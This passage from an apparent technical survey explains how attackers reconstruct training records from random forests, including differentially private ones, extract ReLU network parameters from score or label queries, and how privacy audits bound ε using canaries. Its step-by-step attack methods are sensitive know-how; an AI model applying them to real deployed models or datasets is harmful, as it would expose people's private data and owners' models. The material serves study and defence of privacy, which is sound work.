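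The solver's running time also grew moderately with the number of training records, N, roughly as N^1.7 for COMPAS and N^2.4 for the credit-card data. It reconstructed 1,500 COMPAS records without an error in about two hours. If that trend continued, all 7,206 COMPAS records would take a little over a day, although the solver's software interface could not handle the largest problems. Reconstruction did not require an accurate forest. The solver perfectly reconstructed the training data of some COMPAS forests that classified only 58 per cent of new cases correctly.

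With bagging, the solver recovered about 90 to 95 per cent of the data, and adding more trees did not raise this further. To find out why, Ferry and colleagues gave the solver the real data and had it find only the likeliest assignment of records to leaves. That assignment determined nearly every attribute, so the remaining error comes mainly from uncertainty about which records each tree used. Bagging is often on by default, so the "completely" in the paper's title does not describe a typical forest, although an error of 5 to 10 per cent still exposes most of the data.

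An attacker who already knew some attributes of everyone in the data recovered the remaining attributes with less error, but knowing some people's complete records did little to help recover other people's. Ferry and colleagues suggest that this is because bagging provides a weak form of differential privacy, which protects the rows of a dataset but does not directly protect its columns.

### Noisy counts as unknowns

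*Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) applies the attack to forests that satisfy DP. In the design studied, the software picks every tree's conditions at random without using the data, so only the leaf counts use privacy budget. All the trees use the same records, so by composition they share the budget equally. With ε = 5 and ten trees, each tree gets 0.5. The budget need not be divided further within a tree, because adding or removing a person changes only one count, by 1. Each count therefore gets Laplace noise of scale 1/0.5 = 2, truncated to a whole number.

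The attack treats the true counts as further unknowns. For each published count n*, the solver chooses a true count n, which implies that the noise was n* − n. The true counts in each tree must add up to the number of records, and the records must fit them as before. The solver searches for the dataset that meets these conditions and makes the noise most probable. Suppose a leaf has a published count of 3. At scale 2, the noise is 0 with probability 0.39, +1 with probability 0.12 and +2 with probability 0.07. Based on this leaf alone, the most likely true count is 3, but the solver will choose 2 or 1 if that fits better with the other trees.

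Gorgé and colleagues used the same three datasets, again with 100 training records. On COMPAS, with ten trees of depth 5, the results were:

| Total ε | ε per tree | Noise scale | Share of attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.07 |
| Random guessing, no forest | – | – | 0.21 |

At ε = 0.1, the noise is typically as large as the training set, and the attacker would have done better to ignore the forest. More trees did not always help the attacker, because each extra tree leaves less of the privacy budget for the others. At ε = 1, going from ten to twenty trees raised the error from 0.16 to 0.28. The attack also worked when the solver did not know the number of records, with an error of 0.09 at ε = 5.

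### What random guessing leaves out

Gorgé and colleagues conclude that forests with meaningful DP guarantees can still leak substantial portions of their training data. According to their abstract, the only forests that fully resisted the attack predicted no better than a constant answer, and Vidal and Ferry repeat this in their survey. The detailed results are less stark. A few forests, mostly those with a single tree or with 20 to 30, beat the constant answer and gave the attacker no advantage. (The accuracy figures are for the training records, not for new people.)

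The larger problem is the comparison with random guessing. The random guesser knows how many records there are and which attributes go together, but not how common each attribute is. Suppose 10 of 100 people in a dataset have diabetes. Someone who tosses a coin for each person guesses about 50 cases, so about 40 entries are wrong even after the most favourable pairing. Someone who knows that the national rate is 10 per cent could put ten cases in arbitrary places, and the pairing would match them all to the real patients. The error would be zero, although this guesser has no idea who is ill.

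With many attributes, a guesser would also need to know how they are correlated, for example that older people tend to have longer criminal records. A forest is useful only if it captures such patterns, and DP does not guarantee that they stay hidden. Any useful forest should therefore help an attacker who initially knows nothing about the population. This alone could account for much of the link that Gorgé and colleagues found between accuracy and leakage. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024), a paper on what DP guarantees mean against realistic attackers, argues more generally that a reconstruction rate may be uninformative on its own, because it depends heavily on the data and the error measure.

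A fairer test would score each reconstruction twice, once against the 100 people in the training set and once against 100 other people from the same source. Errors of 0.07 and 0.08 would mean that the reconstructions mostly reflected Florida offenders in general, while errors of 0.07 and 0.18 would mean that the forest had exposed its own training records. Gorgé and colleagues compared their attack only with random guessing and with an attack on the same forests without noise, so their results do not distinguish these cases. The objection is much weaker for the attack on forests without DP or bagging, because general knowledge of a population does not yield 1,500 records without an error.

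### The limits that DP sets

Gorgé and colleagues write in their impact statement that differential privacy does not, at least directly, provide theoretical protection against reconstruction of a dataset. It does provide this protection for any single record. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) proved a limit on such reconstruction in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, which holds even if the attacker knows every other record.

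Without DP, such an attacker may need little else. A logistic regression predicts a probability p for an outcome y, which is 0 or 1. At the best fit, the errors p − y add up to zero over the training set, and so do the errors multiplied by each attribute. If the errors for the known records add up to −0.2, and the same errors multiplied by age add up to −10, then the missing record's error must be 0.2 and its error multiplied by age must be 10. That person's age is therefore 10/0.2 = 50. The same division gives every other attribute.

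The limit under DP follows in three steps:

1. Let κ be the attacker's chance of guessing the target record correctly without the model. "Correctly" can mean exactly, or within some chosen margin of error.
2. Suppose the owner trains the model without the target record. The model then adds nothing to what the attacker already knew about it, so the chance of success is still at most κ.
3. Putting the record back multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, and that includes the outcomes that lead the attacker to the right guess. The chance of success is therefore at most κ · e^ε.

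If the target is a four-digit licence plate number in a photo, κ is 1 in 10,000. At ε = 5, the attacker's chance of recovering it is at most 1.5 per cent. An ε that gives little protection against membership inference can therefore still make an attacker very unlikely to reconstruct unusual details.

The limit is useless when κ · e^ε exceeds 1, as it does for a yes-or-no attribute at ε = 1. In that case, applying the DP inequality to the wrong guesses gives a limit of 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − κ). A general theorem in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* yields both formulas and covers inference of both single attributes and whole records.

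Both formulas use only ε, which describes the worst possible output. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) obtains tighter limits by using the distribution of the noise. Consider all sets of outputs whose total probability is at most κ when the target record is absent. The highest probability that any such set can have when the record is present is an upper limit on any attacker's success rate. For DP-SGD, one can estimate this limit by drawing many random noise sequences and keeping the share κ that the target record would make most likely.

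In one experiment, the attacker had to pick the target from ten candidates after 100 training steps at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. When each step used about 1 per cent of the data, the upper limit on the attacker's success rate was 20 per cent, and the best attack achieved about 15 per cent. When each step used 99 per cent, the limit was 35 per cent and the attack achieved 32 per cent. Since ε was the same in both cases, ε alone does not determine how well a model resists reconstruction.

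The theorem also applies to the forests that Gorgé and colleagues attacked. With ten trees, one person adds 1 to a single count in each tree, and at ε = 5 each of those ten counts has noise of scale 2. The evidence reaches its maximum factor of e⁵, or about 148, only if all ten noise values favour the attacker, which is very unlikely. The last column of this table accounts for how unlikely that is.

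| Chance of guessing right without the forest | Limit from ε = 1 alone | Limit from ε = 5 alone | Limit for ten trees at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 99.7% | about 93% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.3% | about 19% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.5% | about 0.9% |

*Unifying* applies the same approach to the 2020 US census, whose state-level data satisfy DP with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Under a standard analysis, the release could raise an attacker's chance of inferring an attribute by more than 99 percentage points. *Unifying* calculates a maximum increase of 52 points.

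The accuracy of the attack on forests cannot be compared directly with these limits. At ε = 1, an attacker guessing a yes-or-no attribute of a particular person, who would otherwise have to toss a coin, can be right at most 82 per cent of the time. For ten trees the tighter limit is about 62 per cent. The solver got 84 per cent of the COMPAS attributes right, but random guessing without any forest got 79 per cent right on the same scale. The theorem applies to a target fixed in advance and accounts for what the attacker could have guessed anyway, whereas the experiment uses the real data to pair up the records afterwards and counts easily guessed attributes in full.

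So the results do not conflict with DP. At ε = 1, the limits allow only a modest gain on any one person's attributes, so much of the solver's high score must come from the pairing and from attributes that were already predictable. At ε = 5, the forest could expose a good deal about individuals, since a limit of 93 per cent on a coin-toss attribute rules out little. How much of that leakage the solver achieved is unknown without a comparison against people outside the training set.

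## Recovering a network's parameters from its answers

The attack on random forests uses a known model to recover its training data. In model extraction, the model itself is the secret. A rival lender might settle for training a copy that makes roughly the same decisions, but since 2020 a group of cryptographers has pursued the stricter goal of computing the parameters themselves.

### What counts as an exact copy

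Nobody can recover a network's exact stored parameters from its answers, because different parameters can give the same function. For every input, 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) equals 6·ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ + ½). Reordering the units in a layer also leaves the function unchanged, as long as their weights move with them. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, add that an owner could merge two identical units, or delete one whose output has zero weight in the next layer, and no query would reveal the change. Exact extraction therefore means recovering the parameters up to changes like these, which preserve the function.

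Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, made the goal measurable. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-*functionally equivalent* on a set S of inputs if

Pr_(x ∈ S) [ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the permitted error in the score and δ is the share of inputs on which the error may be larger. They are unrelated to the ε and δ of differential privacy. An exact copy has both at zero. Two classifiers that are each right 95 per cent of the time can disagree on 10 per cent of inputs, so a copy that only matches the original's accuracy can be far from exact.

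Carlini and colleagues argue that extraction is a problem in cryptanalysis, the study of breaking ciphers. A block cipher such as AES passes a message through many rounds, each with a linear step and a small nonlinear one, and a secret key determines the result. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks messages, sees their encryptions and tries to work out the key. A ReLU network also alternates linear and nonlinear steps, and its parameters correspond to the key. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks. Neural networks have to be accurate, and their designers don't usually consider this kind of attack, so it would be surprising if the networks resisted it.

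ReLU networks also have the weakness that a small change to the input nearly always changes the output in proportion. Cipher designers take care to avoid this, so changing one bit of a message scrambles the whole encryption.

The same paper points out a gap in "secure inference", a family of cryptographic protocols that let a customer get a prediction without seeing the model. The security proofs cover only the computation, not what the prediction itself reveals, so an attacker can extract the model even when the protocol works perfectly.

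### How a bend reveals a unit's weights

Take a very small network with two inputs:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) + x₁

It has one hidden unit, which is active when 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 is positive. An attacker who can query f but does not know the numbers in it can proceed as follows:

1. Find a bend. Along the line x₁ = 1, the slope in the x₂ direction is −3 at x₂ = 0 and 0 at x₂ = 8, so f must bend somewhere between. At the midpoint, x₂ = 4, the slope is 0, which puts the bend between 0 and 4. Further halving leads to x₂ = 3.
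2. Measure the gradient on each side of the point (1, 3) by comparing f at inputs a tiny distance apart. It is (7, −3) on one side and (1, 0) on the other.
3. Subtract one gradient from the other. The difference is (6, −3), or 3 times (2, −1). Everything that did not switch at the bend cancels, which leaves the direction of the unit's weights.
4. Calculate the bias. The unit's input is zero at the bend, so 2·1 − 3 + b = 0 and b = 1.

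The point (1, 3) is a *critical point* of the unit. The difference between the gradients does not show which side the unit is active on. Subtracting in the other order gives (−6, 3), which would fit a unit with weights (−2, 1) and bias −1 that is active on the opposite side. A unit's *signature* is its weights up to an unknown factor, which may be negative. Finding the signature and the sign of that factor are separate tasks, and progress on them has been uneven.

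The sign does not matter for this f, because f also equals 3·ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 7x₁ − 3x₂ + 3. The term x₁ bypasses the ReLU, so the linear part can absorb the change. Ordinary fully connected networks have no such bypass. Suppose the last term of f is instead a second unit, ReLU(x₁). For positive x₁ the gradients are the same as before, but the attacker can now test the sign by changing x₂ alone, which does not affect the second unit's input. From (1, 3), lowering x₂ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, while raising x₂ by 0.1 has no effect. The first unit is therefore active when x₂ is lowered, so its weights point along (2, −1).

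### Deeper networks, with scores visible

Once the attacker has the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and treat the second layer as if it were the first. Carlini and colleagues call this peeling off a layer. It raises several difficulties that do not arise in the small example.

A bend could come from any layer. To find the bends from the first layer, the attacker calculates a weight direction at every bend as if it came from that layer. Two bends from the same first-layer unit give the same direction, while bends from deeper units give results that look random, so the attacker keeps the directions that turn up repeatedly.

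In deeper layers, the attacker also cannot change one input of a unit at a time. At any given point, about half the units in the previous layer output zero, and the weights attached to those units have no effect there. Each critical point therefore gives only part of a signature. Suppose one gives (2, −1, 4, ?) and another gives (?, 3, −12, 6). The entries known in both are in the ratio −1 to 4 each time, so the two partial signatures probably belong to the same unit. Dividing the second by −3 gives (?, −1, 4, −2), so the full signature is (2, −1, 4, −2).

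Rounding errors are the third difficulty. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grows to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can prevent recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues overcame this with a refinement step that roughly doubles the number of correct digits in the layers already recovered.

An attack presented at the Crypto conference in 2020 extracted a network with one hidden layer and about 100,000 parameters, trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. The extraction took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's score never differed from the original's by more than about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The deepest network extracted with the attack had three hidden layers and 1,110 parameters.

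The need to find each unit's sign limited the attack. If a layer is narrow enough, the attacker can find an input change that moves one unit alone, as in the example above. In the general case, the attacker had to try every combination of signs in a layer, about a million for 20 units and 2²⁵⁶ for 256 units.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues eliminated the need for this search in work presented at Eurocrypt 2024. Their main technique, the *neuron wiggle*, makes a small input change that moves the target unit much more than the others. If the unit is active, the change passes through to the output; if it is inactive, the ReLU blocks it. Other units also move a little and can hide the difference at any one point, so the attacker repeats the test at about 200 critical points and decides from the combined results. The running time is polynomial: it grows as a fixed power of the number of units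 rather than doubling with each extra one. On a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units, trained to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, the method found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

The experiment on that network, which had 1.2 million weights, assumed that the attacker already had the signatures, so it was not a full extraction. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that the 2020 method could not have supplied those signatures, because in practice it failed beyond the third layer. They traced the failure to two causes. First, when the critical points for a unit are too similar, they give too few independent equations, and the program returns one of many wrong solutions. Second, bends from later layers can be mistaken for bends in the layer under attack. When that layer's units have the same on/off pattern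 at several points, a unit in the next layer is a linear function of the same inputs at those points, so it looks like another unit in the layer under attack.

With both problems fixed and a better way to handle doubtful signs, Liu and colleagues were the first to completely extract trained networks with eight hidden layers, though each layer had only eight units. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's score was within 0.036 per cent of the original on 73 per cent of the input space. The CIFAR-10 network had about 25,000 parameters, nearly all of them in the first layer.

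### When only labels are visible

An attacker with hard-label access sees no scores and so can't measure a gradient, but they can find the decision boundary, where the label changes. In a ReLU network this boundary consists of flat pieces and bends where it crosses a unit's critical points.

Suppose a service calculates the original f but returns only "low" when f is below 1, "medium" between 1 and 4, and "high" above 4. The boundary between "low" and "medium" bends at (1, 3), and the one between "medium" and "high" bends at (4, 9). The line through both bends, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 = 0, gives the unit's weights and bias up to a common factor. One bend is not enough, because the attacker can learn the direction of the boundary on each side from the labels but not the size of the gradients, and so cannot subtract one gradient from the other.

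When the network has more inputs, each bend is a flat piece rather than a point. For an image of 784 pixels, each piece has 782 dimensions and the unit's boundary has 783. Two different pieces from the same first-layer unit are enough to determine that unit's boundary.

Yi Chen and colleagues published the first hard-label attack at Asiacrypt 2024. It took exponential time and worked only on limited kinds of network. At Eurocrypt 2025, Nicholas Carlini, Jorge Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented one that they described as polynomial. It has three stages:

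1. Find two inputs with different labels and halve the distance between them until reaching the boundary. Walk along the boundary in a straight line until it bends, and measure its direction on both sides. Repeat this many times.
2. Group the bends that belong to the same unit, and calculate the unit's signature from each group.
3. To find the sign, start at a bend and walk along the boundary in both directions until a unit in a later layer switches. This tends to happen sooner on the active side, because the ReLU blocks changes on the other. Repeat at 100 to 1,000 bends and take a vote.

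The researchers tested this on trained networks with a program that read some of the internal values directly. They estimated that the full second stage, which would have compared around a million bends with one another, would take weeks.

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much faster way to group bends by unit. The boundary changes direction at each bend, and with suitable scaling, the directions before and after differ by a multiple of the unit's weights. If two bends belong to the same unit, their four directions therefore satisfy a linear equation that they would otherwise be unlikely to satisfy. The paper also gives an even faster test, which estimates the weight direction at each bend and looks for parallel estimates. Grouping 2,000 bends took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the earlier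 method.

On an MNIST network with four hidden layers of 64 units, Chen and colleagues used only labels to recover the signatures of the first two layers and of 26 units in the third. They did not finish extracting that network.

### Units that almost never switch

The Eurocrypt 2025 attack needs at least two bends for every unit, so every unit must switch on and off somewhere in the region the attacker searches. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that deep networks often don't meet this requirement. They trained networks with 20 layers of up to 256 units on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, and fed them random inputs. In each layer they looked for the units that were least often active and least often inactive. These units left their usual state less often in deeper layers, and the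 decline was roughly exponential.

The number of bends an attacker finds for a unit is proportional to how often the unit switches between active and inactive. If a unit is active with probability p, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). For a unit that is inactive on one input in a million, that probability is about two in a million.

A *dead* unit, which is always inactive, does not harm the attack because its output is always zero. A *persistent* unit, which is always active, feeds into everything after it. Ito and colleagues assumed that an attacker had missed one persistent unit in the ninth layer and measured the resulting error in the tenth. With more bends, the error fell at first and then levelled off. The error was smaller in wider networks.

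Their remedy, *cross-layer extraction*, relies on the fact that a persistent unit's ReLU never does anything. Suppose the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and a persistent unit computes u = x₁ + 3x₂ + 10, which is always positive. A unit in the next layer takes 5h − 2u + 7 as its input, where h comes from a unit the attacker has already recovered. Substituting for u gives

5h − 2x₁ − 6x₂ − 13

The attacker can treat h, x₁ and x₂ as this next unit's inputs and study its bends to recover the coefficients (5, −2, −6) up to a scaling factor. The last two coefficients give the direction of the persistent unit's weights, (1, 3). The attacker cannot recover the numbers −2 and 10 but does not need them, because the copy can pass on x₁ + 3x₂ without a ReLU and adjust the next layer's weights and bias to compensate.

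If a layer has several persistent units, each next-layer unit reveals only a mixture of their weights. The attacker then needs at least as many mixtures as there are persistent units, and any set of weights that produces the same mixtures is sufficient. In tests on networks with 1, 2 and 13 persistent units in the fourth layer, the recovered directions matched the true ones almost perfectly. The bends used in these tests had no measurement error, but a real attacker's would.

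The copy is wrong only when one of these units behaves unexpectedly. If each of 33 units has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so, the copy is wrong on at most 33 in a billion inputs, assuming the inputs come from the same distribution and everything else is exact.

Whether extraction is polynomial depends partly on what the attacker wants. A copy that is right on nearly all inputs can ignore switches that almost never happen, but an exact copy requires finding them, and the number of random queries this takes can grow exponentially with depth. The evidence for this growth comes from experiments with random inputs, so it does not rule out a cleverer search that finds the switches sooner. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found no always-active units in the trained networks they studied, which had fewer layers.

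### Trained networks extracted from labels alone

The Eurocrypt 2025 attack was later demonstrated from start to finish using only queries, but its creators used an artificial network. The network's weights were at right angles to one another, and its biases had been adjusted so that each unit was active about half the time, which makes the signs much easier to find.

In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo did the same for trained networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. Their main advance was finding signs without further queries. The boundary's direction on a unit's active side always includes a multiple of the unit's own weights. In the example above, the direction is (1, 0) where the unit is inactive and (7, −3) where it is active, and (7, −3) is (1, 0) plus 3 times the weights (2, −1).

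In a network with many inputs, the direction on the inactive side is usually almost perpendicular to the signature, while the direction on the active side leans towards or away from it. Over about 50 bends, the side on which this angle varies more is probably the active one. Trained weights tend to cluster in certain directions, which blurs the difference, so the method first corrects for the clustering. In a test with exact signatures and bends, it found 506 of 510 signs in a network with layers of 128 units, while walking along the boundary from the same bends found 337.

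The full attack had no such help. The targets had 784 inputs, ten outputs, and four or six hidden layers of 16 units:

| Training data | Hidden layers | Units recovered | Queries | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 74 of 74 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 6 | 103 of 106 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 74 of 74 | 5.3 billion | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 105 of 106 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

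The totals include the ten output units. Each missing unit was active on at most 1 per cent of random inputs. The network with the lowest agreement had no missing units, so the 1.5 per cent of its labels that differed must come from numerical error.

Ito and colleagues measured agreement on random noise rather than on pictures of digits or clothes. A network may give most noise the same label, so a poor copy could also score well. The recovered weights are stronger evidence that the copy was accurate, because after rescaling, every hidden unit's weights were within 10⁻⁵ of the true ones.

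The number of queries is a serious obstacle in practice. Extracting a network with fewer than 14,000 parameters takes 5.3 billion queries, which would cost $53 million at one cent each. The 106 billion queries for a six-layer network would take more than three years at a thousand per second. Collecting bends accounts for nearly all of these queries.

### Convolutional networks

Networks that process images often use *convolutional* layers, which apply the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in the image. In principle such a layer is a fully connected one in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected their attack to work on convolutional networks without changes. But many of these networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. The output then bends both when a unit switches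 on and when the largest value moves from one position to another.

In 2026 several groups developed attacks on convolutional layers that work when scores are visible, and Chen and colleagues gave the first that needs only labels. Their attack uses the fact that a convolutional layer applies the same kernel at many positions. Bends from different positions can all help recover that kernel, whereas in a fully connected layer the attacker needs several bends from the same unit. The attack recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small and old image classifier, in 12.7 hours with about 2 billion queries. The largest error in any parameter was around 10⁻¹¹. The result does not include the fully connected layers that follow.

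All these attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* that the recovered weights reveal the architecture. For a 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white image, a first-layer unit has 784 weights. If all of them are non-zero, the layer is fully connected. If only a 5-by-5 block is non-zero, the layer is convolutional with a kernel of that size, and the spacing between the blocks of different units shows how far the kernel moves at each step. Where the largest value in a pooling window changes position, two blocks appear together, and their positions reveal the window's size. In the tests, this method correctly identified every network's architecture with only a few extra queries, whether the network returned scores or labels.

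### Other activation functions and partial copies

The geometry requires only a bend in the activation function, so it also applies to variants of ReLU. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. PReLU, the subject of *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025), uses a constant learned during training. The closer the constant is to 1, the smaller the bend. With a constant of 0.9 in the small example, the gradients would differ by 0.3 times (2, −1) instead of 3 times (2, −1). In the sign test, the output would change by 0.3 on one side and 0.27 on the other, which is harder to tell apart than 0.3 and zero.

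A leaky unit has a compensating advantage for the attacker, because it never outputs exactly zero over a whole region, so it doesn't hide the weights attached to it. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) recovered between 51 and 57 units in the deepest hidden layer of an artificial test network when it used Leaky ReLU, and none when it used ReLU. The advantage did not hold for every network and layer.

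The same paper handles an incomplete extraction by fixing the weight directions already recovered and training the remaining parameters on the target's labels. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the resulting copies agreed with the originals 56 and 58 per cent of the time, more often than copies trained from labels alone but far from functional equivalence. The program had access to gradients, hidden values and true weights, so these were not black-box attacks. When the researchers withheld the true weights from the sign search, it found fewer correct signs, yet on small test networks the final copies still agreed closely with the originals. High agreement is therefore not evidence that an attacker has recovered the parameters.

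### The distance to large models

Most of these attacks rely on the same set of assumptions:

- The attacker knows the number of layers and units.
- The service accepts any numbers as input, including ones that no real image would contain.
- The network calculates with high precision, usually 64 bits.
- The activation function has a sharp bend. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid have no critical points.

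Assuming that the attacker knows the architecture is the least restrictive condition, since attackers can now work it out in many cases. The precision of the outputs matters more. At (0, 0), f is 3 and its slope in the x₁ direction is 7, so increasing x₁ by 0.001 should give 3.007. In the common 16-bit half-precision format, the nearest available value is about 3.0078, so the attacker would measure a slope of 7.8. A larger step reduces this rounding error but may cross other bends, and a large network has a great many of them.

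*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that the query attacks do not apply to the convolutional networks it studies, because these are larger, use 16-bit arithmetic and have layers that widen. The attacks are even less suited to language models. Users can usually submit only tokens from a fixed list, so they cannot change an input by 0.001, and many of these models use smooth activation functions. VaultGemma has a billion parameters, roughly 70,000 times as many as the largest network that anyone has fully extracted from labels. Attacks on deployed language models have used a different method and have so far recovered only some of the parameters.

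None of this proves that large networks are safe. In 1993 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that deciding whether even a three-unit network can fit a given list of inputs and outputs is NP-complete. As with the random forests, that result concerns the hardest cases, and it assumes that someone else chose the inputs. An attacker who chooses the inputs can look for bends. One who can also get close to the hardware may not need to search for signs, because a recent attack cited in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* uses electromagnetic measurements to detect whether individual units are active.

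## Statistical audits of private training

A proof of differential privacy applies to a training program only if the program does what the proof assumes. A *privacy audit* tests this by attacking the program and calculating a lower bound on ε from the attack's success. If the lower bound is above the claimed ε, the claim is false.

### From error rates to a limit on ε

The auditor starts with a marked record, or *canary*, such as an image with a deliberately wrong label. The simplest kind of audit then has four steps:

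1. Train the model many times with the canary in the data and many times without it.
2. Run a membership attack on each finished model.
3. Count how often the attack answers "member" with the canary present (the true positive rate, or TPR) and with it absent (the false positive rate, or FPR).
4. Invert the limit that DP places on these rates, which gives ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Suppose the attack has a TPR of 40 per cent and an FPR of 5 per cent, and δ is negligible. The ratio of TPR to FPR is 8, so ε is at least ln 8, or about 2.1. A program with ε = 1 would allow a TPR of at most 13.6 per cent at that FPR, so a claim of ε = 1 would be in doubt.

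It would not yet be refuted, because both rates are estimates from a limited number of runs. Auditors commonly use the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count. They then put the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR into the formula. At 95 per cent confidence, the same observed rates give these results:

| Runs with the canary, and again without | Lowest plausible TPR | Highest plausible FPR | Lower limit on ε |
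|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.3% | 11.3% | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 37.0% | 6.5% | 1.73 |
| 10,000 | 39.0% | 5.4% | 1.97 |

With 100 runs of each kind, the audit narrowly fails to refute the claim that ε = 1. The number of runs also limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can establish. Even if the program published its training data, an attack that made no mistakes in 100 runs of each kind would show only that ε is at least 3.3.

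The auditor also has to choose the score threshold above which the attack classifies the target record as a member of the training set. Picking the best threshold after seeing the results would overstate the leakage. Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, choose a set of candidate thresholds on separate runs, then widen the confidence intervals to account for testing several thresholds.

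An audit can refute a privacy claim but cannot confirm it, because a low result may only mean that the attack was weak. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the result can depend on the choice of attack. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, three leading attacks with the same FPR detected largely different members, as did three copies of a single attack that differed only in their random seeds. At an FPR of 0.1 per cent, combining attacks gave five times the TPR of the best single attack. In an audit, that improvement would raise the lower limit on ε by ln 5, or about 1.6, before allowing for sampling error.

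### Many runs and worst-case records

In 2019 Bargav Jayaraman and David Evans found that the ε values they estimated from attacks were five to ten times lower than the proved limits. To find out whether the proofs were loose or the attacks were weak, researchers gave the attacker more power. Matthew Jagielski, Jonathan Ullman and Alina Oprea used canaries designed to have an unusually strong effect on training. Milad Nasr and colleagues then tested a series of increasingly powerful attackers. The strongest had all the access that the proof for DP-SGD allows, including access to the model after every step. Its success matched the theoretical limit, so the proof is tight for an attacker of that kind.

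A single training step shows why such an attacker does so well. Suppose the clipping length is C, the noise has standard deviation σC, and the auditor inserts a canary gradient of length C in a direction that no other gradient uses. Along that direction, the noisy sum is centred on C with the canary and on zero without it. If σ = 1 and the attack answers "member" when the sum along that direction exceeds 1.5C, its TPR is 31 per cent and its FPR is 6.7 per cent. No attack can have a higher TPR at that FPR, so this attack reaches the limit set by the privacy proof.

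Auditors use "white-box" and "black-box" in a slightly different sense from other attackers. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a white-box auditor as one who sees the weights and gradients throughout training and can insert gradients directly. A black-box auditor can only add training records and examine the finished model. Black-box audits are closer to what an outsider could do, but they usually find less leakage.

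Michel and colleagues studied an intermediate case, in which a company releases several versions of a model as it collects more data. Suppose a hospital publishes the average result of a blood test after every 100 patients. The average is 50.0 after the first 100 and 50.4 after 200, so the second group's average was 50.8. An auditor who put a canary in the second group only has to find its effect among 100 patients, however many the hospital adds later. If the hospital published only the final average, each new group would dilute the effect further.

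The same idea worked on a simple clothing-image classifier trained with DP-SGD. As the number of releases grew, only the white-box attack that used successive versions kept its lower bound on ε above zero. The results also depended strongly on when the auditor inserted the canary.

### One run with many canaries

Training a large model hundreds of times for an audit is out of the question. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced the many runs with many canaries in one run:

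1. Prepare a number of canaries and toss a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. Train the model once.
3. Give each canary a score, for example by how well the model fits it.
4. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses.

Turning that count into a limit on ε was the difficult part. Under the group rule, changing 1,000 canaries allows a privacy loss of 1,000ε, which makes the audit useless. Steinke and colleagues instead used the fact that the coin tosses are independent. They proved that if training satisfies ε-DP and the auditor makes r guesses, then

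Pr[at least v correct] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, e^ε/(e^ε + 1)) ≥ v]

The right-hand side is the probability of at least v successes in r independent trials, each succeeding with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). A positive δ adds a term that is small as long as δ is small compared with one divided by the number of canaries.

Suppose an auditor makes 200 guesses and gets 170 right. At ε = 1, each guess could be right with probability at most 0.73, so the expected number of correct guesses would be at most about 146. The observed 85 per cent corresponds to an ε of 1.7, with a 95 per cent lower confidence bound of 1.4. The audit would therefore refute a claim of ε = 1 after a single training run.

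Steinke and colleagues tried the method on a CIFAR-10 image classifier whose training had been proved to satisfy ε ≤ 4. Their white-box audit gave ε ≥ 1.8, so the true ε could be anywhere between 1.8 and 4. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5 per cent.

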